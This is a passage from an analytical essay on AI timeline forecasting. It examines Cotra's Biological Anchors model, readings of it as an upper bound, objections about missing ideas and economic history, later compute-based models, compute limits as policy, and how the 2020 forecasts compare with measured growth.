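The fullest version of this defence is Karnofsky's *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Karnofsky grants that Cotra's model "acts as if" developers will train one enormous network by blind trial and error on long, difficult tasks, which he thinks they almost certainly won't do. He expects narrow systems to prove useful first and bring in money, data and attention, until some combination of broader systems can automate enough of science to be transformative. He also grants that computing power is probably not the only obstacle. He notes that climate models are meant to include every major influence on temperature, whereas Bio Anchors leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter.

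Cotra anticipated much of this in her report's section on other paths, which Karnofsky quotes in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. She writes that by the time the expensive route is affordable, somebody may plausibly have built transformative AI "through that route or any cheaper route". The cheaper route could be a completely different kind of AI, or a range of technologies that together transform the economy. According to Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, she thought the latter might be more likely than a single giant training run.

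The argument relies on the fact that transformative AI arrives as soon as any one route to it succeeds. The chance that it arrives by a given year is therefore at least the chance that a particular route succeeds by then. Suppose the costly route has a 50 percent chance of succeeding by 2052, and all the other routes together have an independent 20 percent chance by then. The chance that at least one succeeds is 60 percent. Whatever the other routes are, the total can't be below 50 percent.

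This defence is a good answer to Yudkowsky's complaint that the builders of AGI will use methods Cotra didn't foresee. If they use a better method, AGI arrives sooner and the bound still holds.

Cotra used the argument more cautiously. She agreed that, taken alone, it implied her probabilities were too low, and some of her technical advisers were fairly confident that they were. But she had already allowed for unknown routes within each anchor, and other simplifications pushed the estimate the opposite way, so she treated the result as "a rough central estimate". She thought it was too optimistic about the near term and too pessimistic about the far term, so for her the model gives a bound only in the long run.

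Karnofsky turns the bound into ranges of probability that he thinks a reasonable person could defend:

| Transformative AI by | His estimate | Range he could sympathise with | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% | Some plausible training runs are affordable, but fifteen years may be too short to solve everything else |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% | Developers can afford nearly any run based on the size of the brain |
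| 2100 | Two-thirds | One-third to 90% | Developers can afford about as much computation as evolution used |

These ranges are wide enough to include the views of most people who argue about AI timelines. They exclude people who dismiss the possibility, as Karnofsky intended, because he was trying to decide how seriously to take the idea that this century could be the most important in history. He would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2060, which on most topics he would translate into a probability of 60 to 65 percent. He lowered it to 50 percent because he thought such a large claim carried a burden of proof.

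Reading the model as a bound also protects it from the objection that its date is too late. Alexander concluded in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that a date centred on the 2050s no longer seems plausible. That is a serious problem for a prediction of the year, but an upper bound can be decades too late and still be correct. However, the bound gives little warning of an early arrival.

### Whether the costly route would work

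The bound holds only if the costly route would work once someone could afford it. If there is only a 60 percent chance that it would, its chance of success by 2052 in the earlier example falls from 50 to 30 percent. The total chance then falls from 60 to 44 percent, below the 50 percent that was supposed to be a minimum.

An older bound of this kind has already failed. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky has a character, Humbali, argue that Moravec's estimate for the brain, 10¹³ operations per second, must at least limit the date of AGI. Humbali says that if the best supercomputers could perform 10¹⁹ operations per second, people would almost certainly have AGI already. Yudkowsky notes that ten of Google's computing clusters could together do that in 2021. A million times Moravec's estimate was not enough, because a fast computer can't produce AGI until someone knows what to run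 on it. Cotra's bound is better supported, since she includes the computation needed for training and starts from a method that already produces useful systems. But she still assumes that the method works at a much larger scale.

In Yudkowsky's imagined dialogue, Open Philanthropy suggests that its calculation is at least a soft upper bound. He replies that this assumes the design can produce human intelligence at all. He considers that assumption probably false, given his expectation that GPT models would soon level off. He adds that the first AGI might have a major component that isn't a neural network, in which case Cotra's estimates of parameters and training examples might describe properties that the system doesn't have.

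Karnofsky didn't expect the exact GPT design to work either. He thought something "not too far off" was a strong contender, especially with decades to develop new methods and training environments. He called this claim "tentative and probably true", reversing Yudkowsky's verdict. Neither man argued the point at length, even though the bound depends on it. Language models have since improved well beyond the level Yudkowsky expected, but developers changed the training as well as the scale. This fits Karnofsky's looser claim better than Yudkowsky's expectation, though it doesn't show that continuing this way will produce AGI.

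The expensive route could also fail for lack of suitable training data. One commenter on Karnofsky's reply argued that language models were a lucky case, because predicting the next word is a useful exercise and text is plentiful, and that nobody knew what data or environments would teach a system to do the hardest work. Another commenter answered that money can usually buy data. A company that spends $10 billion on a training run could spend another billion on 2,000 trained professionals, paying each $100,000 a year for five years to build training environments. The first commenter thought this answer confused the data a transformative task would need with the data people had chosen to collect because it was easy.

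Spending money works well against a data shortage when people can describe the missing data and recognise it when they see it. It works less well for abilities that take years to show results, such as good judgement about which research to pursue. Even so, a shortage that takes ten years to fix moves the bound by at most ten years, and the bound fails completely only if the shortage can't be fixed.

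### Rerunning evolution

If ordinary training never produces AGI, defenders of the model can still appeal to the evolution anchor. Evolution produced general intelligence by varying brains and keeping the ones that worked, a process that required no understanding. A large enough search of the same kind should therefore succeed on computers. This argument is the best reason to believe that some amount of computing power would be enough, because it doesn't depend on a theory of intelligence.

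But it gives a much later bound than 2052. In Cotra's model, the price of computing levels off at 10²³ FLOP per dollar. If the American economy grows by 3 percent a year until 2100, 1 percent of its GDP will be about $2 trillion, which buys 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP at that price. Cotra assumed that better methods could reduce the evolution requirement by up to five orders of magnitude, from 10⁴¹ to 10³⁶ FLOP. The two quantities are close by 2100, which fits Karnofsky's remark that the evolution anchor implies about a 50 percent chance of transformative AI this century.

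The closeness makes this bound fragile. Once the price of computing has levelled off and methods have stopped improving, affordable computing power grows only as fast as the economy, and another factor of ten takes nearly eighty years. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, argues that the estimate counts the computation needed to simulate neurons but not the computation needed to simulate the complex environment in which the animals lived. Sempere doesn't know how large the error is, but thinks it could be many orders of magnitude. An error of even three orders of magnitude would put the evolution route out of reach this century on Cotra's other assumptions. Shimi, replying to Karnofsky, accepted that simulating evolution in enough detail would give an upper bound, but objected that nobody knows how much detail is enough.

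Money also can't remove the obstacle that Benson-Tilsen raises in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, which is that evolution had to take a long series of steps one after another. A total in FLOP doesn't measure the length of that series. Cotra's estimate covers 10¹⁶ seconds of animal life, or about 300 million years. If a simulation updates each neuron 200 times per simulated second, the whole history takes 2 × 10¹⁸ sequential steps, or more than sixty years at a billion steps a second. Extra chips can simulate more animals at once, but they can't shorten that time, because a generation can't start before its parents exist.

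Nobody would replay the history so literally. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman lists some simple shortcuts. Researchers could select for intelligence the whole time, avoid repeating the same fatal mutations, and use gradient descent to find improvements. They could also keep what a network has learned, while animals pass on little more than their DNA. Researchers already know how to do all of this, so some shortcuts don't need the new ideas that Benson-Tilsen expects.

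Each reduction in compute makes the search less like evolution and more like ordinary deep learning. Evolution shows that the full process can work, but this doesn't automatically mean that a process that leaves out most of the steps can work too. Someone who doubts that deep learning can reach AGI will have much the same doubts about a simulation that depends on gradient descent.

### Passing through the possible requirements

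In the same interview, Shulman also uses evolution to argue that AI research is passing through the possible compute requirements unusually fast, so the chance of AGI in any given year is unusually high. He doesn't try to show that any particular requirement is right.

He begins with the computing power that researchers use to train AI systems, which has grown by more than 20 orders of magnitude since 1952, perhaps 24. A little more than half of that growth came before 2010, at roughly 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. The rest has come since, at roughly 0.9 a year, or about four times as fast.

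Next, Shulman considers what someone with no theory of AI should have believed in the 2000s. AGI was unlikely to need as little computation as a fruit fly's brain performs in a minute. It was also unlikely to need more than brute-force evolution with a few simple savings. Between those limits, he would have spread his probability fairly evenly over the orders of magnitude, with some on 10²⁵ operations, some on 10³⁰ and some on 10³⁵. For someone who does this, and who assumes that people will eventually build AGI, the chance in the coming year is

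yearly chance = orders of magnitude covered this year ÷ orders of magnitude remaining

If 16 orders of magnitude remain, the chance of AGI is a little over 1 percent a year at the old pace and between 5 and 6 percent at the new one. Shulman thought the scale-up would cover about half the remaining orders of magnitude in ten years or so, so he put about half his probability on AGI arriving during that time, before counting the rapid progress of language models as further evidence.

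This argument relies on biology much less than Cotra does, since only the upper limit depends on it. If that limit should be nine orders of magnitude higher, 25 orders remain instead of 16, and the yearly chance falls to between 3 and 4 percent. That is a large drop, but the chance is still well above its level before 2010. The argument also explains why decades of failure are weak evidence about the next decade, as Davidson found when he counted growth in computing power instead of years. It is less welcome to people who expect AGI soon, because spending can't keep growing so fast forever, and once it slows, AGI becomes less likely in each later year than it was during the scale-up.

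Benson-Tilsen accepts the reasoning only for a world in which every necessary input is growing quickly, and he thinks the supply of original thinkers, or "great natural philosophers", is not growing quickly. The number of AI researchers has risen, but many of the newcomers think alike and enlarge, apply or vary existing ideas. Suppose the next decade covers half the possible range of computing power but only a fifth of the possible range of ideas. If AGI needs enough of both, and the two requirements are independent, the chance of reaching AGI in that decade is 10 percent, instead of the 50 percent implied by computing power alone.

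The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, raised a similar doubt, asking how many of deep learning's breakthroughs had come from a few people such as Sutskever. Shulman agreed that some researchers contribute more than ten times as much as the average. But he described machine learning as an experimental field where much of the work is engineering and people learn an enormous amount by trying things. If he is right, more computing power also leads to more ideas, because researchers can run more of the experiments that reveal them, so computing power and ideas don't grow independently.

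The old methods that became competitive only with better hardware give Shulman some support. But somebody had to think of those methods before hardware could reveal their value. Benson-Tilsen's objection is therefore strongest if AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet, and much weaker if the idea is already in an old paper but untested.

### Later models

Newer compute-based models rely less on comparisons with the brain, and most do not need them. They still assume that effective compute drives progress, but they use other evidence to estimate how much AGI requires.

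| Model | What replaces the biological anchor | Objections that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) | The length of text over which a model can pass for a person | Missing ideas; economic history |
| Davidson's takeoff model (2023) | A curve from computing power to the share of mental work automated, with a default endpoint taken from Bio Anchors | All three |
| Epoch AI's GATE (2025) | A similar curve inside a model of the whole economy | Missing ideas; economic history, mainly about arrival |
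| AI Futures Project's model (December 2025) | The length of tasks that AI agents can complete | Missing ideas; economic history |

The Direct Approach starts from the scaling laws of language models. A model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts human text. Some loss is unavoidable, because people are not fully predictable, and the rest measures how much the model's writing differs from a person's. As this excess shrinks, a judge has to read more text to tell the two apart. With an excess of 0.01 per token (in natural-logarithm units), an ideal judge needs about 460 tokens to reach odds of 100 to 1, and with an excess of 0.001, about 4,600. The Direct Approach then estimates how much computing power would make the two indistinguishable over something as long as a scientific paper. This estimate is also an upper bound, since a system might do a scientist's work without imitating one so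 closely.

Yudkowsky's case against biological comparisons does not apply to this calculation, but the problem of missing ideas remains and is harder to see. Nobody can observe the unavoidable part of the loss directly, so researchers estimate it by extending the curve for existing models. If those models lack an ability that people have, the curve may level off above the true minimum. A model could then reach the estimated limit and still be easy to distinguish from a person.

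Davidson's takeoff model replaces Cotra's single threshold with gradual automation. By default it assumes that existing methods could automate all mental work with 10³⁶ FLOP, in line with Bio Anchors, and 20 percent of it with 10³² FLOP. When AI can do about 6 percent of the work, investors notice and spend more. AI also takes over part of the research on chips and algorithms, which speeds up further automation. Sarma and colleagues credit the model with showing how strongly any forecast of takeoff speed depends on assumptions about automation. They also warn that the new parameters are as uncertain as the old ones and dominate the results.

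The model assumes that enough computing power would make existing methods sufficient, which Benson-Tilsen doubts. Making the last tasks a thousand times harder while leaving the requirement for 20 percent unchanged would misrepresent his view, because it would also make the easy tasks easier, which the idea of a missing ingredient does not imply. The code calculates the early requirements from the gap between 20 and 100 percent. Widening that gap reduces the computing power needed to automate the first 5 percent of work by more than a factor of ten, so investment takes off sooner.

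GATE includes a similar relation between computing power and automation in a model of economic growth. Automation raises output, which pays for more chips and research, but the tasks that people still do can slow growth. The model therefore includes the bottlenecks that Jones thought enthusiasts ignored, though users have to set their severity. Users also have to estimate how much computing power full automation requires, so the model doesn't answer the outside view about arrival.

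The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, bases its model on the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this "time horizon" as the time a skilled person would need for tasks that an agent completes in half of its attempts. According to Sarma and colleagues, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The AI Futures Project relates the horizon to effective compute, estimates the horizon AI needs to take over the coding in AI research, and then models how automation speeds up further progress.

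Time horizons measure what AI systems do, so they are a much more direct guide than the number of synapses in a brain. But someone still has to choose how long a horizon is enough for AGI. Requiring a year of work instead of a month adds about three and a half doublings, or roughly two years at the measured pace. The tasks also need clear endings that a tester can score, and Benson-Tilsen expects AI to improve at such tasks without gaining the creativity he thinks AGI requires. If he is right, the horizon could pass any chosen length while AI still lacked the ideas needed for AGI.

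## Whether some setting of the model can stand in for these views

Kokotajlo thought almost anyone who disagrees with Bio Anchors could still use it. In a review under *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra's 2020 post asking for comments on her work, he wrote that the model "doesn't actually assume anything", or perhaps makes a few very plausible assumptions. For example, someone who thinks AI lacks data, not computing power, can enter very large compute requirements and replace the rate of algorithmic progress with the rate at which developers gather data. If Kokotajlo is right, the three objections are unusual settings and don't require an argument about the model's structure.

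### Why matching the dates is too easy

The output of Bio Anchors, as *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* describes it, is the probability that developers can obtain the computing power that transformative AI requires by a given year. Let C(t) be the effective compute that the best-funded developer can afford in year t, and let G(x) be the probability that an amount x is enough. The chance of AGI by year t is then

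F(t) = G(C(t))

Suppose a critic has a forecast F, from any source. As long as C rises every year, each amount of effective compute first becomes affordable at one particular time. The user can set G at that amount to the critic's probability of AGI by that time. Because F never falls as time passes, G never falls as x rises, so G is a valid requirement distribution. The model then returns the critic's forecast exactly. If the critic thinks AGI may never arrive, the user gives that probability to requirements that nobody will ever be able to afford.

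A user can make the model reproduce Benson-Tilsen's forecast, but this achieves little because the compute requirements entered would have nothing to do with Benson-Tilsen's reasons. The forecast has a median of about 2075 and gives a roughly 6 percent chance of AGI within twelve and a half years. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, a user can match both numbers by giving a 6 percent probability to requirements less than 7 orders of magnitude above the largest training run of 2023, and a 50 percent probability to requirements less than 29 orders above it.

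The construction fails only if affordable computing power stops rising, but it becomes awkward when the rise is slow. Late in Cotra's forecast, the computing power developers can buy grows only with the economy, at 3 percent a year, so fifty years of possible dates would have to fit into about two-thirds of an order of magnitude.

A match between dates is no evidence that the model represents a critic's reasoning, because two people can agree on every date and still disagree about what would change their minds. The model can express a view only if a single setting reproduces both the view's dates and how those dates would change with new evidence. A user who enters new numbers after every piece of news is working out the dates some other way and copying them into the model.

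### Two clocks

Two hypothetical forecasters both give a median of 12 years until AGI. The first thinks AGI requires more computing power than developers can afford today. If the amount they can afford grows 3.6-fold a year, her median requirement is 6.7 orders of magnitude above today's level. The second thinks developers already have enough computing power but still need three ideas, which researchers will find one after another. His dates follow an Erlang distribution with a rate of 0.223 ideas a year, or about one every four and a half years. Her requirement distribution reproduces his whole forecast, so both give a 39 percent chance of AGI within ten years.

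Two pieces of news separate them:

| News | Waiting for computing power | Waiting for three ideas |
|---|---|---|
| None | Median 12 years, 39% within ten years | Median 12 years, 39% within ten years |
| Effective compute will gain twice as many orders of magnitude a year | Median 6 years, 82% within ten years | No change |
| Researchers find one of the three ideas today | No change | Median 7.5 years, 65% within ten years |

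No single requirement distribution can produce both columns. For a given growth in effective compute, the dates determine the distribution, which determines how far the dates move when that growth changes. The forecaster who thinks AGI depends on new ideas could set the model to match his dates today, but it would give him the wrong dates as soon as chips improved faster than expected.

The absence of AGI supports both accounts equally. If ten years pass without AGI, effective compute grows as expected, and nobody can tell whether any ideas have arrived, then both forecasters will give a 43 percent chance of AGI in the following five years. Telling the accounts apart therefore requires evidence about the causes, such as whether any ideas have arrived.

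The two clocks are deliberately extreme, since more computing power also speeds up discovery by letting researchers run more experiments, as Shulman argued. If faster growth in computing power raised the rate of discovery by a fifth, the median wait for three ideas would drop from 12 years to 10, which is much smaller than the drop from 12 to 6. To represent this effect, the model would need a new parameter for how much computing power speeds up discovery.

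### Ideas as a requirement or as a shortcut

"AGI depends on new ideas" can mean two things. If a new idea is required, AGI arrives when researchers have found it and there is enough computing power, whichever happens later. If the idea is only a shortcut, AGI arrives when researchers find it or when the expensive method that works without it becomes affordable, whichever happens first.

Let A be the chance that computing power is sufficient by some year, and B the chance that the idea has arrived. If the two are independent, the chance of AGI by that year is

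- A × B if the idea is a requirement
- 1 − (1 − A) × (1 − B) if the idea is a shortcut

When A and B are both 50 percent, the first formula gives 25 percent and the second gives 75 percent. If computing power and ideas each follow the 12-year clock above, the median date for AGI is about 16 years away when it needs both and 8.5 years away when either is enough. So a critic who says only that the model leaves out new ideas hasn't said whether its dates are too early or too late.

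LeCun thinks human-level AI requires a new idea, because no amount of training on text will produce it. But he expects his preferred design to need much smaller models. If so, developers may already have enough computing power for it, and the date of human-level AI would then depend only on when someone works out the idea. Benson-Tilsen also thinks ideas are required, though he is less sure that any are still missing.

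Yudkowsky mostly treats new ideas as ways to reach AGI sooner, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* interprets his argument this way. On that reading, AGI comes before Cotra's date either because deep learning succeeds quickly or because somebody invents a replacement in the meantime. Karnofsky also relies on the earlier of two dates when he calls the model a bound.

But Yudkowsky also expected GPT models to level off, which would make a new idea a requirement. His position is therefore a mixture, and a mixture can look like a forecast that ignores ideas. Suppose someone thinks a new idea is equally likely to be a requirement or a shortcut. The average of the two formulas is (A + B) ÷ 2. If both clocks have the same distribution, this average is that same distribution, with a median of 12 years. But the forecast still depends on both compute and ideas. Doubling the growth of effective compute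 lowers the median to about 8 years, and finding one idea lowers it to just under 10.

### Testing the objections

Each of the three objections contains several claims, and they don't all pass or fail together.

| Claim | Do existing settings express it? | Would an added term? |
|---|---|---|
| The biological anchors measure the wrong things | Yes | Not needed |
| New knowledge lowers the requirement faster than Cotra assumed | Yes, if the decline is steady | Yes, for sudden drops |
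| Nobody knows how much computing power AGI needs at a given level of knowledge | No | No |
| AGI needs several more ideas | No, only the dates | Yes, an ideas clock |
| AGI needs data that developers don't have | Only roughly | Yes, a data clock |
| Each increase in computing power has a small chance of producing AGI | Yes | Not needed |
| Each year of research has a small chance of producing AGI | No, only the dates | Yes, a calendar clock |
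| AGI would not cause explosive growth | No | Only a model of the economy |

The objection to the anchors is the easiest to express in the model, and Kokotajlo did so by replacing all six with his own distribution. Shimi, interpreting Yudkowsky's argument in a reply to Kokotajlo, thought this didn't address the real problem. On Shimi's reading, anyone who knew how to turn computing power into AGI would know how to build it, and AGI would be very close. That standard is too strict, because a forecaster can have useful evidence about how much compute AGI requires without knowing how to build it.

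The claim that knowledge lowers the requirement can also be expressed in the model. Yudkowsky even proposes a way to include it, for people who insist on using biology. He places the requirement between the computation evolution used and the computation of a single brain, and has it move towards the brain's as people learn more about building AI. He thinks it had fallen by ten orders of magnitude since 1960, which is a halving every 1.8 years, slightly faster than the two to three years Cotra assumed.

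However, he advises against extending this movement into the future, and that refusal is the part of his view that no setting can express. He accepts the Bio Anchors premise that AGI arrives when a falling requirement for computing power meets a rising supply. But he won't specify how much computing power AGI would require at each level of knowledge.

A very wide requirement distribution doesn't capture this. Suppose AGI is D orders of magnitude away, growth in computing power closes g orders a year, and new knowledge closes r orders a year. The wait is

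years to wait = D ÷ (g + r)

If g is 0.3 and r is 0.1, doubling g shortens the wait by 43 percent. If r is 3 instead, doubling g shortens it by 8 percent. Someone who has no idea what r is can't tell how much the date depends on chips, let alone what the date is. A user could try many values of r and report the whole range of results. That would represent Yudkowsky's view fairly, but it would amount to declining to forecast, as he would presumably agree.

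The existing settings can't express the missing-ideas view, for the reason the two clocks show. Even Cotra's category for requirements beyond the evolution anchor gives the wrong dates. She assumed those requirements rule out transformative AI this century, so a user who gives the category half of the probability gets a forecast that can't pass 50 percent before 2100. But Benson-Tilsen's forecast reaches 50 percent around 2075 and should keep rising as researchers find more ideas.

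Adding a term to the model solves this. The term gives the date by which researchers will have found the missing ideas, based on how many there are and how fast researchers find them. AGI then arrives on that date or the date when enough compute is available, whichever is later. Doubts about the number of ideas become ordinary doubts about a parameter. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's report already distinguished steady algorithmic progress from a "breakthrough" that takes a transformative model from "impossible" to "broadly feasible". The essay compares the kind of change Yudkowsky expected to the aeroplane, which nobody could build in 1900 but people could build by 1920. A halving time can't describe such a change, because there is no earlier compute requirement to halve. Cotra's measurements of algorithmic progress come from tasks that computers could already do,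 such as recognising images, so they don't help estimate how often breakthroughs happen.

Kokotajlo's suggestion for modeling a shortage of data works only roughly. Replacing the rate of algorithmic progress with the growth of data makes the date depend on data, as it should. But falling chip prices still raise C(t) and bring the date forward. Someone who thinks a lack of recordings of robots at work is holding back AGI should expect it sooner if developers deploy more robots, but not if the same chips get cheaper. A model that tracked data separately from compute would make that distinction.

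The results are most mixed for economic history. One version of Davidson's calculation treats each 1 percent increase in the largest training run as an attempt at AGI, so it is already a compute-based model. Giving the first attempt about a 1 in 6,000 chance of success reproduces his results for 2036. A user could enter the matching distribution of compute requirements directly, and the forecast would adjust correctly to faster or slower growth in computing power.

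The two versions of the model apply the same rule about repeated failure, but only the one that counts computing power makes the chance of AGI depend on it. Suppose the largest training run had stopped growing for ten years from 2020. The version that counts computing power would have included no new attempts, and so would have given no chance of AGI in that time. The version that counts calendar years, with Davidson's preferred first-year chance of 1 in 300, would still have given a 2.7 percent chance.

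The claim about economic effects is outside the model, because Bio Anchors gives a date for training a system and does not model output afterwards. Economic growth enters only through the limit on what developers can spend. Cotra did consider effects before that date, and thought networks trained on short tasks could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5 percent of valuable work, such as customer service calls and scheduling. But a person can accept all of this, expect AGI in 2030, and still think income will keep growing by 2 percent a year.

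A huge compute requirement would misrepresent that person's doubts about growth, because the model would then predict that capable AI is far away, which people who expect slow adoption needn't believe. A delay between AGI and its effects would represent those doubts better. If the effects come forty years after AGI, doubling the growth of effective compute moves AGI from 12 years away to 6, but the effects only from 52 to 46. The length of the delay depends on firms, laws and workers, so a forecaster would have to estimate it from evidence about them.

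### Whether every rejection is an extreme setting

A defender of the model can answer that the tests above used moderate settings. Suppose the user puts AGI 1,000 orders of magnitude away and assumes that better methods will close 83 of those orders each year. The wait is again 12 years, but doubling the growth in computing power from 0.3 to 0.6 orders a year now brings AGI forward by only about two weeks. The model appears to represent the view that only ideas matter, with no change to its structure.

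This reply is better than it looks, because it removes the most obvious difference between the two clocks. But it fails if ten years pass and researchers know that they haven't found any of the three missing ideas. The forecaster waiting for ideas will still expect to wait 12 years. Under the extreme setting, only about two years remain, because the model assumes a steady trend in which better methods have closed 830 orders of magnitude by then, even if nothing important has happened.

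The user can repair this by replacing the steady trend with sudden drops at random dates, each standing for an idea. The model then behaves correctly, but it has become the ideas clock with its results in FLOP. This repair changes the model's causal structure, and the unit no longer measures anything that anyone could buy. In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Samuel Dylan Martin wrote that including a completely different method this way requires an enormous and very uncertain "speedup factor", which then contains all the uncertainty the forecaster started with.

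Kokotajlo's wording allows for much of this. He recommended "variations" on Cotra's model, with "extensions" for whatever else a forecaster considers important, such as progress in collecting data. With enough extensions, the framework can hold nearly any view that specifies what causes AGI. That flexibility is reasonable to want from a framework, but Cotra's spreadsheet doesn't offer it. The need for extensions also undermines the claim that the model assumes nothing. A user can get any dates from the model, but it has strong assumptions built in about what moves those dates.

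### What this means for limits on computing power

These differences matter most to a government considering a limit on computing power, because such a limit directly changes one of the causes. The simplest case is a strict limit that stops effective compute from growing at all, with computing power and ideas each assumed to follow the 12-year clock.

| What AGI is waiting for | Median wait without the limit | Median wait with the limit |
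|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 12 years | No AGI while the limit holds |
| Ideas | 12 years | 12 years |
| Both | 16 years | No AGI while the limit holds |
| Either one | 8.5 years | 12 years |

Three of these forecasts could come from people who all say that ideas matter, yet the limit does nothing in one, delays AGI by three and a half years in another, and prevents it in the third. Believing that ideas are missing isn't by itself a reason to think a limit would be useless, because if AGI also needs more computing power, withholding that power is enough to prevent it.

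A real limit would be weaker, because governments can restrict chips and training runs more easily than they can restrict better methods. Under Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025, effective compute grows by 0.39 orders of magnitude a year, of which better methods contribute 0.12. If a limit stopped the rest of that growth, a 12-year wait would become 39 years. A fixed limit would also loosen over time, because at Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress the same permitted training run becomes ten times as effective about every eight years. A government would have to keep lowering the limit to hold effective compute steady.

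Once a limit on computing power is in force, the date of AGI depends on how quickly people learn to build it within that limit. Even someone who fully accepted Bio Anchors would then need to forecast how quickly new ideas will come. The limit might also slow the discovery of those ideas, for the reason Shulman gave. If it halved the rate of discovery, the median wait for three ideas would rise from 12 years to 24.

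Yudkowsky's view implies that no such limit is safe forever. To show how far progress could go, he imagines a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995. He also notes that deep learning lets developers replace knowledge with computing power. A limit would therefore block the routes that need the least understanding and leave open those that need more. How long it would delay AI depends on the function he says nobody knows.

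Benson-Tilsen's view suggests a policy other than limiting chips. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he includes moratoria on capabilities research among the standard measures that might work. A moratorium would slow the development of new ideas more directly than a limit on chips would. But a moratorium would probably be harder to enforce, because inspectors can find a large data centre much more easily than a few people working on a theory.

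## How the 2020 forecast compares with what happened

Nobody has built AGI, so we don't yet know whether Cotra's date was right, but we can now check the growth rates behind it. In 2025 John Crox compared the assumptions of Davidson's takeoff model with measurements from Epoch AI. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses his comparison to explain why Cotra's date now looks about twenty years too late.

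### Forecast growth and measured growth

Each number in this table is a yearly multiple, so 1.3 means growth of 30 percent a year. Cotra gives two rates for spending because she expected it to grow rapidly until 2025 and more slowly afterwards.

| Input | Bio Anchors | Davidson's 2023 model | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 4 until 2025, then 1.4 | 1.9 | About 2.5 |
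| Computing power per dollar | 1.3 | Slightly above 1 | 1.35 to 1.6 |
| Computing power of the largest run | 5.3 until 2025, then 1.9 | About 2 | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 7 until 2025, then 2.5 | 2.5 | 10.7 |

The measured figure for computing power also reflects how long developers keep a training run going, which neither model included.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives 3.6 both as the measured growth in computing power and as the growth in effective compute that Cotra and Davidson had expected. The second use is probably a mistake, because Crox puts the total in Davidson's model at 2.5, and Cotra's rates after 2025 also multiply to 2.5. Crox also gives a slightly higher measured total, about 12.

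Cotra's forecast of spending held up fairly well. She expected a billion-dollar training run by 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $400 million on GPT-4.5, its large 2025 model. Her growth rates for 2020 to 2025 add up to 4.2 orders of magnitude, while the measured rates add up to 5.1, so her forecast of effective compute was too low by a factor of about nine.

The larger difference is in the years after 2025. If growth had then slowed to 2.5-fold a year, as Cotra expected, a gap of twelve orders of magnitude in 2020 would close in the early 2040s. At a steady 10.7-fold a year, it would close around 2032.

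### The error in algorithmic progress

Cotra's largest error was in her forecast of algorithmic progress. Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers implied that methods improved about 1.7-fold a year, and she assumed even slower progress. She also had figures for commercial optimisation software, whose solving time on fixed hardware had halved every 13 months for 21 years, and an older study of six fields with halving times of 13 to 36 months. None of this evidence came from large language models.

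According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, later research showed that the measured speed of progress can differ tenfold between tasks. Measured progress is faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, such as matching a 2012 image classifier, where researchers have already made most of the possible gains.

Dividing twelve orders of magnitude by different growth rates shows how much each error contributed:

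| Growth assumed from 2020 | Orders of magnitude a year | Gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates for the years after 2025 | 0.39 | 2051 |
| Cotra's rates, but methods improve 1.7-fold a year | 0.50 | 2044 |
| Cotra's rates, but methods improve threefold a year | 0.75 | 2036 |
| Cotra's rates, but computing power grows 3.6-fold a year | 0.68 | 2038 |
| Both measured rates | 1.03 | 2032 |

Cotra's decision to slow the rate of algorithmic progress added about seven years to the forecast, and the evidence she started from added another eight. Correcting algorithmic progress alone therefore accounts for most of the change in the forecast, as the essay argues, but correcting the growth of computing power alone changes it nearly as much.

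This is good evidence for the frame, because Cotra chose quantities that researchers could later measure, and correcting two of them moves her forecast close to what many forecasters now expect. Cotra had moved her own median to 2040 by 2022. But her model had given less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the current median. One reason, which Hobbhahn identified in 2022, is that the model used single fixed values for the growth of algorithmic efficiency and the fall in computing prices. These rates turned out to matter more than the compute requirements, for which the model included a huge range of values.

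Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor less important:

| Anchor | Typical requirement (FLOP) | Reached at 2.5-fold growth | Reached at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 2033 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 10³² | 2043 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2049 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁷ | 2056 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2066 | 2037 |

The first and last anchors are 33 years apart at the slower rate but only 12 years apart at the measured rate. Developers have also exceeded the lifetime anchor's typical compute requirement without producing AGI, which is evidence that a higher anchor is right or that the model leaves something out.

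The dates in the last two rows are doubtful because growth may not continue that long. Crox expects electricity supply to start limiting training runs at around 10²⁹ FLOP of actual compute, which developers would reach around 2031 at the measured rate. He also expects the next generation of data centres after 2030 to cost each leading company hundreds of billions of dollars.

### The recalculated date

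When Crox reran Davidson's model, the predicted date for full automation of the economy moved from 2040 to about 2030. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the new date to Epoch AI's measurements, but Crox had also made a second change, and the measured growth rates alone moved the date only to late 2034.

The other change lowered the compute requirement. Crox estimated that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research, and that training them had taken about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. Davidson's model assumes that going from 1 percent automation to 100 percent takes six orders of magnitude more compute. Starting from the 2024 systems, Crox calculated a requirement of about 2 × 10³² FLOP, compared with 10³⁶ in the original model. With both changes, the model gives late 2028. The 2030 date is an average over scenarios that range from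 2026 to 2035.

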